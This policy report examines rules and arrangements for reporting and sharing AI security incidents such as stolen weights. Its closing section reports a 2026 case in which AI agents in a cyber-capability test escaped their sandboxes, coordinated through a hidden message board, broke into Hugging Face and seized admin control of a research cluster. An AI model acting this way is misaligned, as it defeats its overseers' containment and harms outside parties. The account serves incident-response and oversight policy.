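The reporting period starts when the developer learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm, what the developer is doing and what it thinks the authorities should do. The developer can note anything it doesn't yet know. Updates follow at least every four weeks until the developer has dealt with the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. If a copy of the model remains outside the developer's control abroad, the updates could continue for a very long time.

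Gomez and colleagues argue that current rules mostly require confirmed harm before a developer has to report. This is broadly true of the AI Act, but the Code may be an exception. It lists weight exfiltration as a separate category, alongside death and damage to health, and defines it as access to the weights, or their transfer out of secure storage, by the model itself or by someone unauthorised. The definition does not require harm, and it would apparently cover an intruder who reaches the weights without copying them.

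A developer could still argue that it does not have to report the theft of a model. The duty applies to "serious incidents", and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any other reading. A theft with no known victim might then be only a "near miss", which does not require its own report. The deadlines also apply to events that the model's involvement "led to", a phrase that fits a model that copies itself to outside systems better than one that is stolen. The Commission's lawyers could reply that stealing something so expensive to make is itself serious harm to property.

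The drafters probably intended the broader reading, since they had little reason to name exfiltration if it added nothing to the other categories. But the text isn't entirely clear, and a sentence of official guidance could easily clarify it.

### Reporting duties in the United States and China

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is unauthorised access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury". The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The third is a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around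 controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Only the fourth kind requires no harm, and it doesn't cover theft by a person. It is hard to apply even to misbehaving models. Arnold and Llerena thought it was unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in qualified.

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. But both deadlines apply only to critical safety incidents, and a theft of model weights doesn't count as one until somebody is hurt. Read literally, the law doesn't require a developer to warn anyone before then, even if the developer knows that the thieves plan an attack next week.

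Gomez and colleagues quote a wider definition that also counts damage to property. That definition comes from the whistleblower section of SB 53, where it helps determine which employees the law protects. It doesn't extend the company's duty to report.

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers the same four kinds of incident as California's law but sets a shorter deadline. Developers must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which may pass them to "other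 governmental entities". That phrase might cover foreign agencies, but the law doesn't specify. Illinois's SB 315 defines an incident the same way, Arnold and Llerena note, so all three states share the gap on theft.

Arnold and Llerena would make theft and loss of control reportable even when nobody has been hurt. They point out that existing state laws require very little information, so covering more events would not be a great burden. A California report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

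No federal statute appears to require developers to report stolen weights. The White House task force's demand for immediate disclosure might cover a theft once the process for it is finished. If a federal standard is adopted, California and New York can each let developers follow it instead of the state's own, provided it is at least roughly as strict.

China has the shortest deadline. Since 1 November 2025, network operators there have had to report serious cyber incidents within an hour of spotting them or risk penalties, according to a press report reposted by Dissent (2025), in *China slaps 1-hour deadline on reporting serious cyber incidents*. Network operators include anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services on one, which would cover a Chinese AI developer. These are general cybersecurity rules, so the developer would have to report a stolen model only if the theft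 counted as a serious incident. The report would go to Chinese authorities, and foreign partners would still depend on Beijing to pass the news on.

### Ninety days

Suppose intruders copy an American company's model on day 0. The company has signed the EU's Code, and it notices the theft on day 20. On day 90, criminals use the model to attack a hospital in an EU country, and the company learns that day that its model was used. The hospital restores its systems the next day, but a patient has died. Assume also that New York's law is already in force.

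| Rule | What starts the clock | Latest first report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third step of the proposed test | Discovery of the theft, with the copy not contained | Day 20 |
| Code of Practice, if theft alone counts | Discovery of the theft | Day 25 |
| Code of Practice, if harm is necessary | Discovery that the theft led to harm | Day 95 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Discovery that the theft led to harm | Soon after day 90, with no fixed limit |
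| New York's RAISE Act | Reasonable belief that the theft led to a death | Day 93 |
| California's SB 53 | Discovery that the theft led to a death | Day 105 |

If more deaths seemed imminent, both state laws would require a warning within 24 hours, by day 91. A Chinese developer in the same position would have had to report on day 20 if the theft counted as serious.

The trigger affects the timing of the report far more than the deadline does here. New York's deadline brings the report forward by 12 days compared with California's. A trigger that doesn't depend on harm having occurred brings it forward by at least another 68 days. Under the broader reading of the Code, the AI Office would have had a first report by day 25 and two updates by day 81, all before the attack. It could have used that time to warn other governments, though the Code doesn't require it to.

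The assumption about day 90 is also optimistic. The hospital's technicians would find traces of an intrusion but couldn't tell from them whose model had helped to plan it. If nobody connected the attack with the theft, the clocks that depend on harm would never start. However, no reporting rule can help during the first 20 days, because the developer doesn't yet know about the theft. On day 20, the developer can warn people whether or not a law requires it to.

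### False alarms and the "always notify" diseases

Early triggers will sometimes be wrong. A terabyte leaving the network may be a badly configured backup. A foreign model may give answers similar to the original's because its maker distilled the original without obtaining its weights. If the US government alerts another government over a backup, officials there will take the next warning less seriously. Gomez and colleagues accept that escalating on weak evidence can cause needless disruption and damage trust in the process.

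Developers have their own reasons to wait. An early report describes the incident when staff understand it least, and writing it takes time from people who should be containing the damage. The report may also later be used in court. The Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* is cautious about whether this will hold in practice.

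Under the International Health Regulations, officials normally ask four questions about an outbreak: whether it is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. If the answer to at least two is yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours. Countries must always report smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS, without going through the questions. Officials do not have to show that an outbreak is already severe, because by the time that was clear, it might be too late to contain it.

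The list is short, so it produces few reports, and it spares officials an argument about severity during an emergency. The theft of a highly capable model seems to suit similar treatment. Such thefts should be rare and are very hard to reverse, and the harm may come months later in another country. A reporting duty does not ensure that governments will comply when a warning would embarrass them.

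The precedent gives Gomez and colleagues somewhat less support than they want, though. A country that finds a case of smallpox must notify the WHO, which then assesses the event and decides whether to declare an international emergency. Under the proposed AI test, a theft triggers mobilisation without that intermediate assessment. The health rules also don't remove the need to establish what has happened. A laboratory can usually identify smallpox quickly, whereas investigators of a suspected theft may need weeks to rule out a backup error. The list is therefore a good argument against waiting for harm, but a weaker response to the worry that no theft took place.

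A two-stage rule would address most of that worry. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, already requires companies in critical sectors to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. For AI, Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest sending a bare notice first and the details later if a full report would interfere with containment. For stolen weights, a reasonable suspicion could trigger a short, confidential alert stating how confident the developer is. Confirmation of the theft would then trigger escalation, even if no one had yet been harmed.

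Much of the wording for a reporting rule already exists. The Code has a usable definition of exfiltration, and New York's "reasonable belief" is a sensible point to start the reporting period. Regulators would still have to decide which models are dangerous enough to qualify. They could list each of these models when its developer finishes safety testing, so that security staff who discover a theft only have to check the list.

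## What members tell each other and what they hold back

The developer whose model was stolen has to decide what to put in its warning. Its security staff have the addresses of the servers abroad, a description of the software flaw that let the intruders in, a timeline of every system they entered, and test results showing what the model can do without safeguards. The hosting company needs the addresses and little else. Other developers need to know about the flaw because they may run the same software. A foreign government would want the test results to judge how serious the threat is. No recipient needs the whole file, which would also help anyone trying to steal another model.

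### Sorting information into tiers

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, offers a way to sort such a file. She wrote for the British and American AI safety institutes, which knew far more about the leading models than the other members of the new international network. She asks whether each kind of information includes sensitive or proprietary material, and whether a leak could advance research into AI capabilities or harm national security.

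If both answers are no, the institutes should share the information by default, a tier Thurnherr calls "No Brainers". If either answer is yes, the information is "High Trust", and the institutes should keep it from the network for now, though they might give it to a close ally. Anything less clear falls into a "Gray Area", where the institutes decide case by case.

The table applies her questions to the information a coordination centre might pool. Her list does not include weaknesses or technical signs of an attack, so the tiers for those two are estimates.

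| Information | Use to defenders | Damage if it leaks | Tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident definitions | Members report the same events in the same terms | Almost none | No Brainer |
| Technical signs of an attack, such as server addresses | High for days or weeks, while the attackers still use them | Attackers learn that someone has spotted them, and move | Probably Gray Area |
| Weaknesses, such as software flaws and jailbreaks | High | High until the developer fixes them | Probably High Trust until fixed, then Gray Area |
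| Test results | Help others judge how dangerous a model is | Show rivals and criminals which abilities to pursue | High Trust before the model's release, Gray Area after |
| Detailed reports of break-ins | Show how intruders got past real defences | Show the next intruders how to do it | High Trust |
| Model weights | Little, except for checking a suspected copy | The same as a theft | High Trust |

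Weights clearly belong in the most guarded tier. Reports of break-ins at AI companies are harder to place, because other defenders could learn so much from them. Thurnherr puts them in the same tier because a detailed report exposes the company's vulnerabilities, so a leak could lead to the theft of a model. She grants that sharing them would build trust between the institutes and give other countries time to prepare for misuse of a stolen model, but she doubts that the network, as it stood in 2025, was the right place for such sensitive information. She also warns that companies may stop confiding in their own country's institute if it shares their secrets, which would leave the network with less information than before.

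Thurnherr allows for less detailed reports, which would suit the developer here. It could tell the network which model the thieves took, roughly what the model can do and that a copy is running abroad, but leave out how they got in. A detailed report also becomes less dangerous once the developer has repaired the flaws it describes. A centre could therefore hold back the full account for, say, six months and then release it so that others can learn from it.

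The choice is harder when the recipient is a rival state. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that tests of whether a model can help build weapons draw on secret knowledge about weapons. They think rivals could more safely work together on shared protocols and on ways to verify claims about AI systems. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of its permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Procedures for isolating a server or preserving its logs might also be simple enough to share without revealing anything sensitive.

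### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The most developed arrangement for sharing such information is the agreement that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. Their experts and lawyers spent about a year working out what it should cover, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum had earlier arranged for researchers at other firms to hear about some findings that members were publishing, including several jailbreaks that Anthropic had found.

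The agreement covers three categories of information:

- vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data
- threats, meaning attempts to get unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who the attackers may be, how they operate and what technical traces they leave
- capabilities of concern, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and acting without human control

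The Frontier Model Forum also limits what recipients may do with the information. It lists nine permitted uses, all of which must serve safety or security, including detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards, preparing for incidents and finding flaws in a company's own systems. A member that learns of a rival's dangerous new capability may build a test for it but may not use the information to add the capability to a product. This rule is probably hard to enforce, because engineers who have read how a rival's model works will still know it when they return to other projects.

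The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum also used the information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In May it added that the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms. Neither document gives the number of warnings members sent, how fast they sent them or whether any warning stopped an attack. Members seem to use the channel, but an outsider can't tell how well it works.

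The Forum's best-documented use is for sharing signs of hostile distillation, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to do, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed its part, while the other two and the Forum declined to comment. US officials reportedly estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, so all three had a commercial reason to cooperate. A member that disclosed a break-in, by contrast, would suffer the embarrassment while its competitors learned from the incident. Cooperation on distillation is therefore weak evidence that a member would be equally open about stolen weights.

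A warning about stolen weights appears to fall under the "threats" category. The agreement at first covered only members, but the Forum has since planned a trial with other AI companies and discussed building channels to governments.

### Competition law

The developers in the Forum are competitors, and competition law restricts what competitors may tell each other. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of technical cybersecurity threat data was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Sharing information about prices, costs, customers, output or strategic plans is more likely to raise them, because rivals could use it to coordinate their business. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats the 2014 policy as a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities and signs of attack, but not for agreements about how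 fast to develop models or when to release them.

The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The lack of guidance became more pressing on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow the development of their most advanced models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined him the same day. Within ten days, the companies faced a private lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow down, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

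Officials do not seem to want a special exemption for AI. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", a way for established companies to keep out competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Mondaq points out that official guidance does not stop private plaintiffs from suing, though courts may find it persuasive.

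The lawsuit concerns the pace of development, and warning others about an attack looks much safer than discussing that pace. But one message can do both. If the developer writes that intruders exploited a particular flaw, it is sharing technical threat data, but if it adds that it will delay its next model by three months as a result, it is also telling competitors about its release plans. Its lawyers would probably delete the sentence about the delay, which defenders don't need.

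### A liability shield that expires on 11 December

A company may also worry that its warning will be used against it in a lawsuit. The main American protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share signs of cyber threats, and measures against them, with each other and the federal government. It shields them from liability when they follow its rules. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) lists the Act's other protections: an antitrust exemption, continued confidentiality for communications with lawyers, confidential treatment of business information given to the government, and precedence over conflicting state laws.

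The Act predates modern AI, and it is unclear how much of an AI incident it covers. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in *AI Integrity* that existing antitrust protections don't necessarily extend to attacks specific to machine learning, such as data poisoning. They want the Department of Homeland Security to create an explicit safe harbour for developers who share information about these attacks. In the case of the stolen model, the break-in is an ordinary cyberattack, so the Act probably covers the server addresses and the software flaw, but it might not cover the test results.

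The Act is also a poor fit for an international centre, because its definitions exclude foreign governments from the outside bodies with which companies may share information. Information can still go abroad through American agencies, but the US government then controls what leaves the country and when. After Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, broke into American telecommunications networks, companies worked with the FBI and other agencies, and information from this work reached 80 other countries, according to Wiley Rein.

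Congress has repeatedly extended the Act for short periods. It lapsed during the government shutdown in October 2025 and again early in 2026, before Congress renewed it until 30 September. A stopgap funding law then extended it to 11 December, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035 and add a definition of AI, but the Senate has been deadlocked over its own version, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has also held up a long renewal over free speech. On 4 December, negotiators were still discussing another stopgap, lasting into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks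 Continue* (2026). It was unclear whether this would extend the Act.

A new lapse might do less damage than industry groups fear. The 2025 lapse seems to have had little effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). But companies may have expected Congress to renew the protection, as it did, and a longer gap could make their lawyers more cautious.

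It would also create a problem for Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched on 14 July 2026. Government agencies and companies use it to find flaws with the help of AI, confirm them and coordinate repairs, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Industry groups told House leaders that the programme depends on the Act's protections. When the programme launched, the administration had not said which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports. This omission is worrying because the clearinghouse collects flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

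### Trade secrets and classified intelligence

A useful description of a weakness may reveal how a developer trains or runs its model. Liability protection does not solve this, since the company mainly fears that a competitor will learn from the description. A confidentiality agreement helps, but the company would have to notice and prove a breach. Holland & Knight lists trade secrets and export controls among the legal risks for developers that agree on a common pace. Both would also matter to an American developer that sent technical details of its model to a centre abroad.

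Governments have a similar problem with intelligence, because sharing it can reveal how they got it. Suppose an American agency knows who rents the foreign servers because it is reading the renters' messages. If it names them, they may work out how it knows and change their methods. The 2015 Act requires the intelligence, defence, homeland security and justice departments to have procedures for sharing both classified and unclassified threat data with companies, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025). Agencies often write a short unclassified version that tells the recipient what to do but leaves out how the agency knows. This protects the source, but the recipient can't judge the evidence, so a host may hesitate to cut off a paying customer on a foreign government's word alone.

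### Labels, intermediaries and anonymous reports

Members who only partly trust each other can limit what a message gives away. The simplest method is to label it. Under the Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST maintains, the sender picks a colour that tells recipients how far they may pass the message on:

- Red is for the individual recipients only.
- Amber allows them to tell people in their own organisation, and its clients, who need to know. A stricter form of amber leaves out the clients.
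- Green allows them to tell their wider professional community.
- Clear puts no limit on sharing.

Recipients see all the information, and the sender relies on them to respect the label. A label that is too strict can also make a warning useless. Amber would be a better choice than red for the server addresses, because a red label would stop the developer's contact at a cloud company from passing them to the colleagues who would block them.

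A developer can report an incident to a neutral intermediary, which passes on the warning without naming the company. The intermediary can also notice when two members report the same intruders, a link neither could have seen alone. But it knows everything members report to it, so they must trust its staff, and spies have a good reason to break in. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), advises treating the sharing system as a high-value asset and protecting it accordingly.

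Keeping a source anonymous is difficult in a small group. If the Forum circulates a report without naming its source, each reader can rule out their own company, which leaves five candidates. A detail about the victim's chips or cloud provider may narrow the list to one or two. Removing such details protects the source, but the other members may need them to tell whether they have the same weakness.

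A centre could instead publish only totals, for example that four of its six members detected attempts to copy weights this quarter. This hides which members they were and how the attackers operated. The number may help a security chief win a bigger budget, but it doesn't help anyone block an attack. Totals can also expose individual members. If the count goes from four to five just after a seventh company joins, the others will suspect the newcomer is the fifth. Statisticians often add random noise to totals to prevent such inferences, but with so few members, enough noise to protect one of them would make the count almost meaningless.

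### Computing on data that nobody can read

Cryptography lets companies calculate a total without showing their own figures to anyone, including an intermediary. Suppose three companies had 4, 0 and 7 break-ins last year. Each splits its number into three random-looking parts whose sum ends in that number, written as two digits. For example, the first company splits its 4 into 31, 58 and 15, which add up to 104.

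| | Part sent to company A | Part sent to company B | Part sent to company C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company A (4 break-ins) | 31 | 58 | 15 |
| Company B (0 break-ins) | 72 | 9 | 19 |
| Company C (7 break-ins) | 45 | 90 | 72 |
| Last two digits of the sum | 48 | 57 | 06 |

Each company adds up the parts in its column and announces the last two digits. The three announcements add up to 111, which ends in 11, the correct total. No company has seen enough parts to work out another's number from them. But everyone learns the total, so if A and B tell each other their numbers, they can subtract both from the total to find C's. The method also can't detect a lie. If C enters 0, the total will be 4 and nobody will know it is wrong.

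A related method, private set intersection, would be more useful against a theft. The developer has a list of IP addresses that the intruders used, and the foreign host has a list of its customers' addresses. The method lets them find any address on both lists without revealing the rest. Scrambling each address with a standard formula wouldn't keep it secret, because there are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, and a computer can quickly scramble them all and look for matches.

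Instead, each side scrambles the addresses with its own secret key. In one common version, the developer turns an address into a number *h*, raises it to a secret power *a* and sends the result. The host raises that to its own secret power *b*. They do the same in the opposite order with the host's list. Since (*h*^*a*)^*b* equals (*h*^*b*)^*a*, an address on both lists produces the same final number, while the others look random. (The arithmetic takes place in a system where it is practically impossible to work backwards to the secret powers.)

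Each side learns roughly how long the other's list is, and at least one learns which entries match. A dishonest participant could fill its list with guesses to find out who the host's customers are, so the host might limit the length of the participant's list. Someone must also get the host to run the software, which may be harder than working out the mathematics.

Confidential computing is a third option. Members encrypt their data so that only an isolated part of a processor can decrypt it, and that part releases only the agreed result. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked it fourth in importance for AI security, mainly as a way to protect weights while a model runs. A centre could use it to compare a suspicious model with the original without its staff seeing either. Members would have to trust the chip's maker and the program running on the chip, and someone would first have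 to obtain a copy of the suspicious model.

### How leaks add up with membership

Small groups keep secrets more easily than large ones. Suppose each member leaks with probability *p* in a given year, independently of the others. All *n* members then keep the secret for the year with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Members | Chance of a leak if *p* = 1% | Chance of a leak if *p* = 0.1% |
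| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (a line between two governments) | 2% | 0.2% |
| 6 (the Frontier Model Forum) | 6% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 30 | 26% | 3% |
| 193 (all UN members) | 86% | 18% |

These probabilities are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often members of such a group leak. But the formula shows the members' security matters as much as their number. Thirty careful members are safer than ten ordinary ones. If nine members each have a 1% chance of leaking and a careless tenth has a 10% chance, the group's risk is about 18%, the same as for nearly 20 ordinary members.

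In practice, leaks are correlated. If all thirty members read their messages on the same platform, one break-in there exposes them all. Because their leaks then tend to happen together, the chance of at least one may be well below 26%, but the damage from it is greater. An intelligence service that badly wants a document raises the chance of a leak, because it will try one member after another, and the risk that year may be far above 1% for all of them. Members may also take less care in a large group, where a leak is harder to trace.

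The right number of recipients depends on what the message contains. An eleventh member adds about 0.9 percentage points to the yearly risk for a group of ten. That increase is acceptable for server addresses, because the attackers will soon abandon them anyway and the new member may be the one that hosts the servers. For a detailed report of a break-in, it may be too much unless the new member has a specific need for the report. A centre should therefore have different distribution lists for different kinds of information, even if all its members have equal status.

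### Who contributes

A centre can also fail because its members take in information but share little. Suppose a company spends 100 hours preparing a report on an attack, and the report saves each of five competitors 60 hours. The group gains 200 hours overall, but the company that wrote the report loses 100 unless the others do the same for it later. Each member is therefore tempted to free-ride by using the others' reports without contributing any.

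ISACs seldom publish what individual members contribute, so there is little public evidence on how often members withhold information. The US Department of Homeland Security shared 12 million unclassified threat indicators and defensive measures with private organisations in 2020, up from 300,000 in 2017, according to WilmerHale. Those figures cover only what the government sent out, and don't show what companies contributed or whether anyone used the data. In 2018, only a handful of organisations outside the federal government were contributing to the department's automated system, while well over a hundred were receiving data from it. The department's inspector general later found that the volume of indicators shared through the system fell by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022.

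Experts still want more sharing. For their agenda, Gekker and colleagues interviewed senior people in the field, held a workshop where 14 participants scored possible priorities, and asked seven more experts how hard each would be to carry out. "Advance information and incident sharing" ranked second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter the theft and sabotage of AI systems. It ranked only sixth in cost-effectiveness, which also accounts for the effort required and how much others are already doing. Incident response playbooks ranked third in cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance.

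These are the opinions of a small group, and several authors work for companies that sell AI security services. Those companies stand to gain more from some other priorities, such as testing and auditing standards, than from information sharing, so self-interest probably doesn't explain how the group ranked information sharing. The agenda describes ISACs as proven in finance, energy and healthcare, but its case for them rests on how they combine rules, reporting and contacts with government, and it gives no figures on participation. A new AI centre would do well to publish its own figures from the start, including how many members contributed and how quickly others acted on what they received.

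Gekker and colleagues suggest discouraging free-riding through membership fees, expectations about contributions, and reporting requirements tied to the benefits of membership. Fees would pay for staff but wouldn't give members a reason to share information. A reporting quota might, though members could fill it with trivial reports. Excluding companies that contribute nothing would be risky, because a thief could exploit a weakness those companies were never warned about. It might be better to send urgent warnings to every member and reserve detailed analysis for those that contribute their own.

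## How a response runs from first warning to recovery

A response is easier to run when only the developer has the model than when someone has stolen it. Suppose a hospital in Portugal finds that intruders used an AI model to plan an attack on its network, and the model runs only on its American developer's servers. The developer still has full control of the model, but it has to hear about the attack before it can act.

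### Eight stages

The work falls roughly into eight stages, which overlap in practice.

| Stage | Who acts | What a centre can add | Where delay arises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preserve evidence | Hospital and developer | Tells each side which records the other will need | Systems delete old logs, or staff rebuild a machine before copying it |
| Confirm | Developer's security staff | Compares evidence from different victims | Each party has only part of the evidence |
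| Classify | Developer, then a national agency | A common severity scale | Teams disagree about what kind of incident it is |
| Notify | Developer and hospital | Current contacts in each country | Lawyers review the message, or nobody knows whom to call |
| Contain | Developer and hosting companies | Asks several companies to act at the same time | Nobody on duty has the authority to stop the system |
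| Help those affected | National response teams and the developer | Looks for other victims and passes on instructions | The developer doesn't know who the victims are |
| Restore | Developer and hospital | Checks that others have made the same repairs | Staff have to test repairs while customers press them to reopen |
| Review | Developer and outside investigators | Circulates the lessons to other members | Companies fear lawsuits and want to protect secrets |

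Responders may have to choose between containing an attack and preserving the evidence. Wiping an infected machine removes the intruder but destroys evidence, so staff normally copy its storage first. If patients are in danger, staff should disconnect the machine at once, even if they lose some evidence.

The hospital should also notify the developer before anyone has confirmed that its model was involved, because the proof is probably in the developer's logs. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for at most 30 days, so a hospital that investigated on its own for five weeks before calling would find the most useful records deleted. A centre could forward a short notice the same night and ask the developer to keep the relevant logs while both sides investigate.

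### The developer's levers

A developer that still controls its model has five main ways to contain an incident:

- **Suspending accounts** is quick and affects few people. It works only on users whom the developer has identified, and they may come back under other names.
- **Restricting functions** means, for instance, cutting off the model's internet access or blocking one type of request. This also stops attackers whom nobody has identified, but it gets in the way of legitimate users with similar requests.
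- **Withdrawing the model** stops everyone from using it.
- **Replacing keys** means cancelling the passwords and digital credentials that intruders may have copied. The victims usually have to do this as well.
- **Repairing flaws** takes longest, because engineers have to find the cause and test the repair. The flaw may be in the model's safeguards or in ordinary software around it.

Suppose 40 of a model's ten million users are attackers, and the developer has identified 30 of them. Suspending those 30 accounts harms almost nobody else but leaves ten attackers with access. Withdrawing the model stops all 40 but also cuts off nearly ten million other people, some of whom may be using it to defend hospitals. Most developers would start by suspending accounts and restricting functions, unless the remaining ten attackers could do something catastrophic.

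### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face went through most of these stages, OpenAI as the developer and Hugging Face as the victim. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. It had turned off many of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models worked in isolated environments called sandboxes as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own.

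Some of the tasks were apparently impossible. Agents stuck on them found ways to leave each other messages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which they expected to hold material about the test. They gained administrator-level control of part of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform.

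The two companies' accounts show who knew what, and when:

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | One team saw an agent exchanging messages and instances of forbidden internet access | |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | |
| 5–7 July | Responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service, repaired it and let testing resume | |
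| 11–16 July | Did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face | Detected the break-in, removed the intruder and told the public on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 17 July | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | |
| 19 July | Received an alert about its own systems and began to stop the test | |
| 20 July | Found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and got in touch | Recognised two of them as credentials it had already replaced |
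| 21 July | Announced that its models were responsible | |

OpenAI had three chances to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. The best was on 5 July, when responders had clear evidence that agents had seized control of an internal service. They took the service offline, saved its storage, cancelled credentials and reported the flaw to the software's vendor. This dealt competently with the security fault but not with the agents' behaviour. Testing resumed on 7 July, and within about a day the agents had used a different flaw to get back on the internet.

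OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of the response did not understand at the time that the agents had built a message board, or what it meant. One team had seen the board in May, and responders had linked it to the alert in June, but this information hadn't reached the people who needed it. An international centre could not have helped much at this point, since it can only pass on warnings it receives.

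A centre might have helped after 16 July. OpenAI and Hugging Face were in touch by 17 July, but OpenAI was asking as a possible victim. They made the connection three days later, when OpenAI found the stolen credentials. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside storage account that appeared in OpenAI's investigation. A centre that had received these clues from Hugging Face could have asked each AI developer to check them against its own records. The methods for matching a host's customers against a list of suspicious addresses would suit this job too.

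The attack on Hugging Face had ended by 13 July, so a faster match would not have prevented it. But the agents then turned to OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator control of a research cluster on 19 July, which a faster match might have prevented. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in three days earlier.

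### Containing it and telling the others

OpenAI used nearly all its available controls on 20 July. It blocked the test, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, cut the research environment's network access and began rebuilding the systems the models had entered. By 23 July it had stopped work with the research model's family and secured the weights, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model itself. On 29 July, staff found one more version from the same family, which had little traffic, and shut it down. It took nine days to find every running version, even though they were all inside one company that owned the machines and wanted to find them.

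Replacing keys was also difficult. On 19 July, agents had regained administrator access with key material left over from earlier activity. An intruder may still have a way in if the response team misses any of the copied keys.

The incident had victims besides Hugging Face. On 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used accounts on four outside services during the incident and said it was still notifying service owners. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that Modal Labs, a cloud company, was one of those affected. Hugging Face then corrected its own post to say that the agents had entered an unsecured application run by a Modal customer and had not compromised Modal's platform. If the platform had been compromised, Modal's other customers would have had to check their own systems. A centre could keep one agreed list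 of affected services, so that customers don't have to piece it together from separate blog posts.

This was a fairly easy test of coordination because both companies are based in the United States, they already did business with each other, and OpenAI came forward as soon as it made the connection. In the Portuguese case, the hospital may never have dealt with the developer and may not recognise the name of one of the developer's servers.

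OpenAI has since changed its procedures. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes monitors that read models' written reasoning and alert staff at any hour. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued because nobody had seen enough reason to stop it. The company is also working out which teams must respond to misbehaving models, who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

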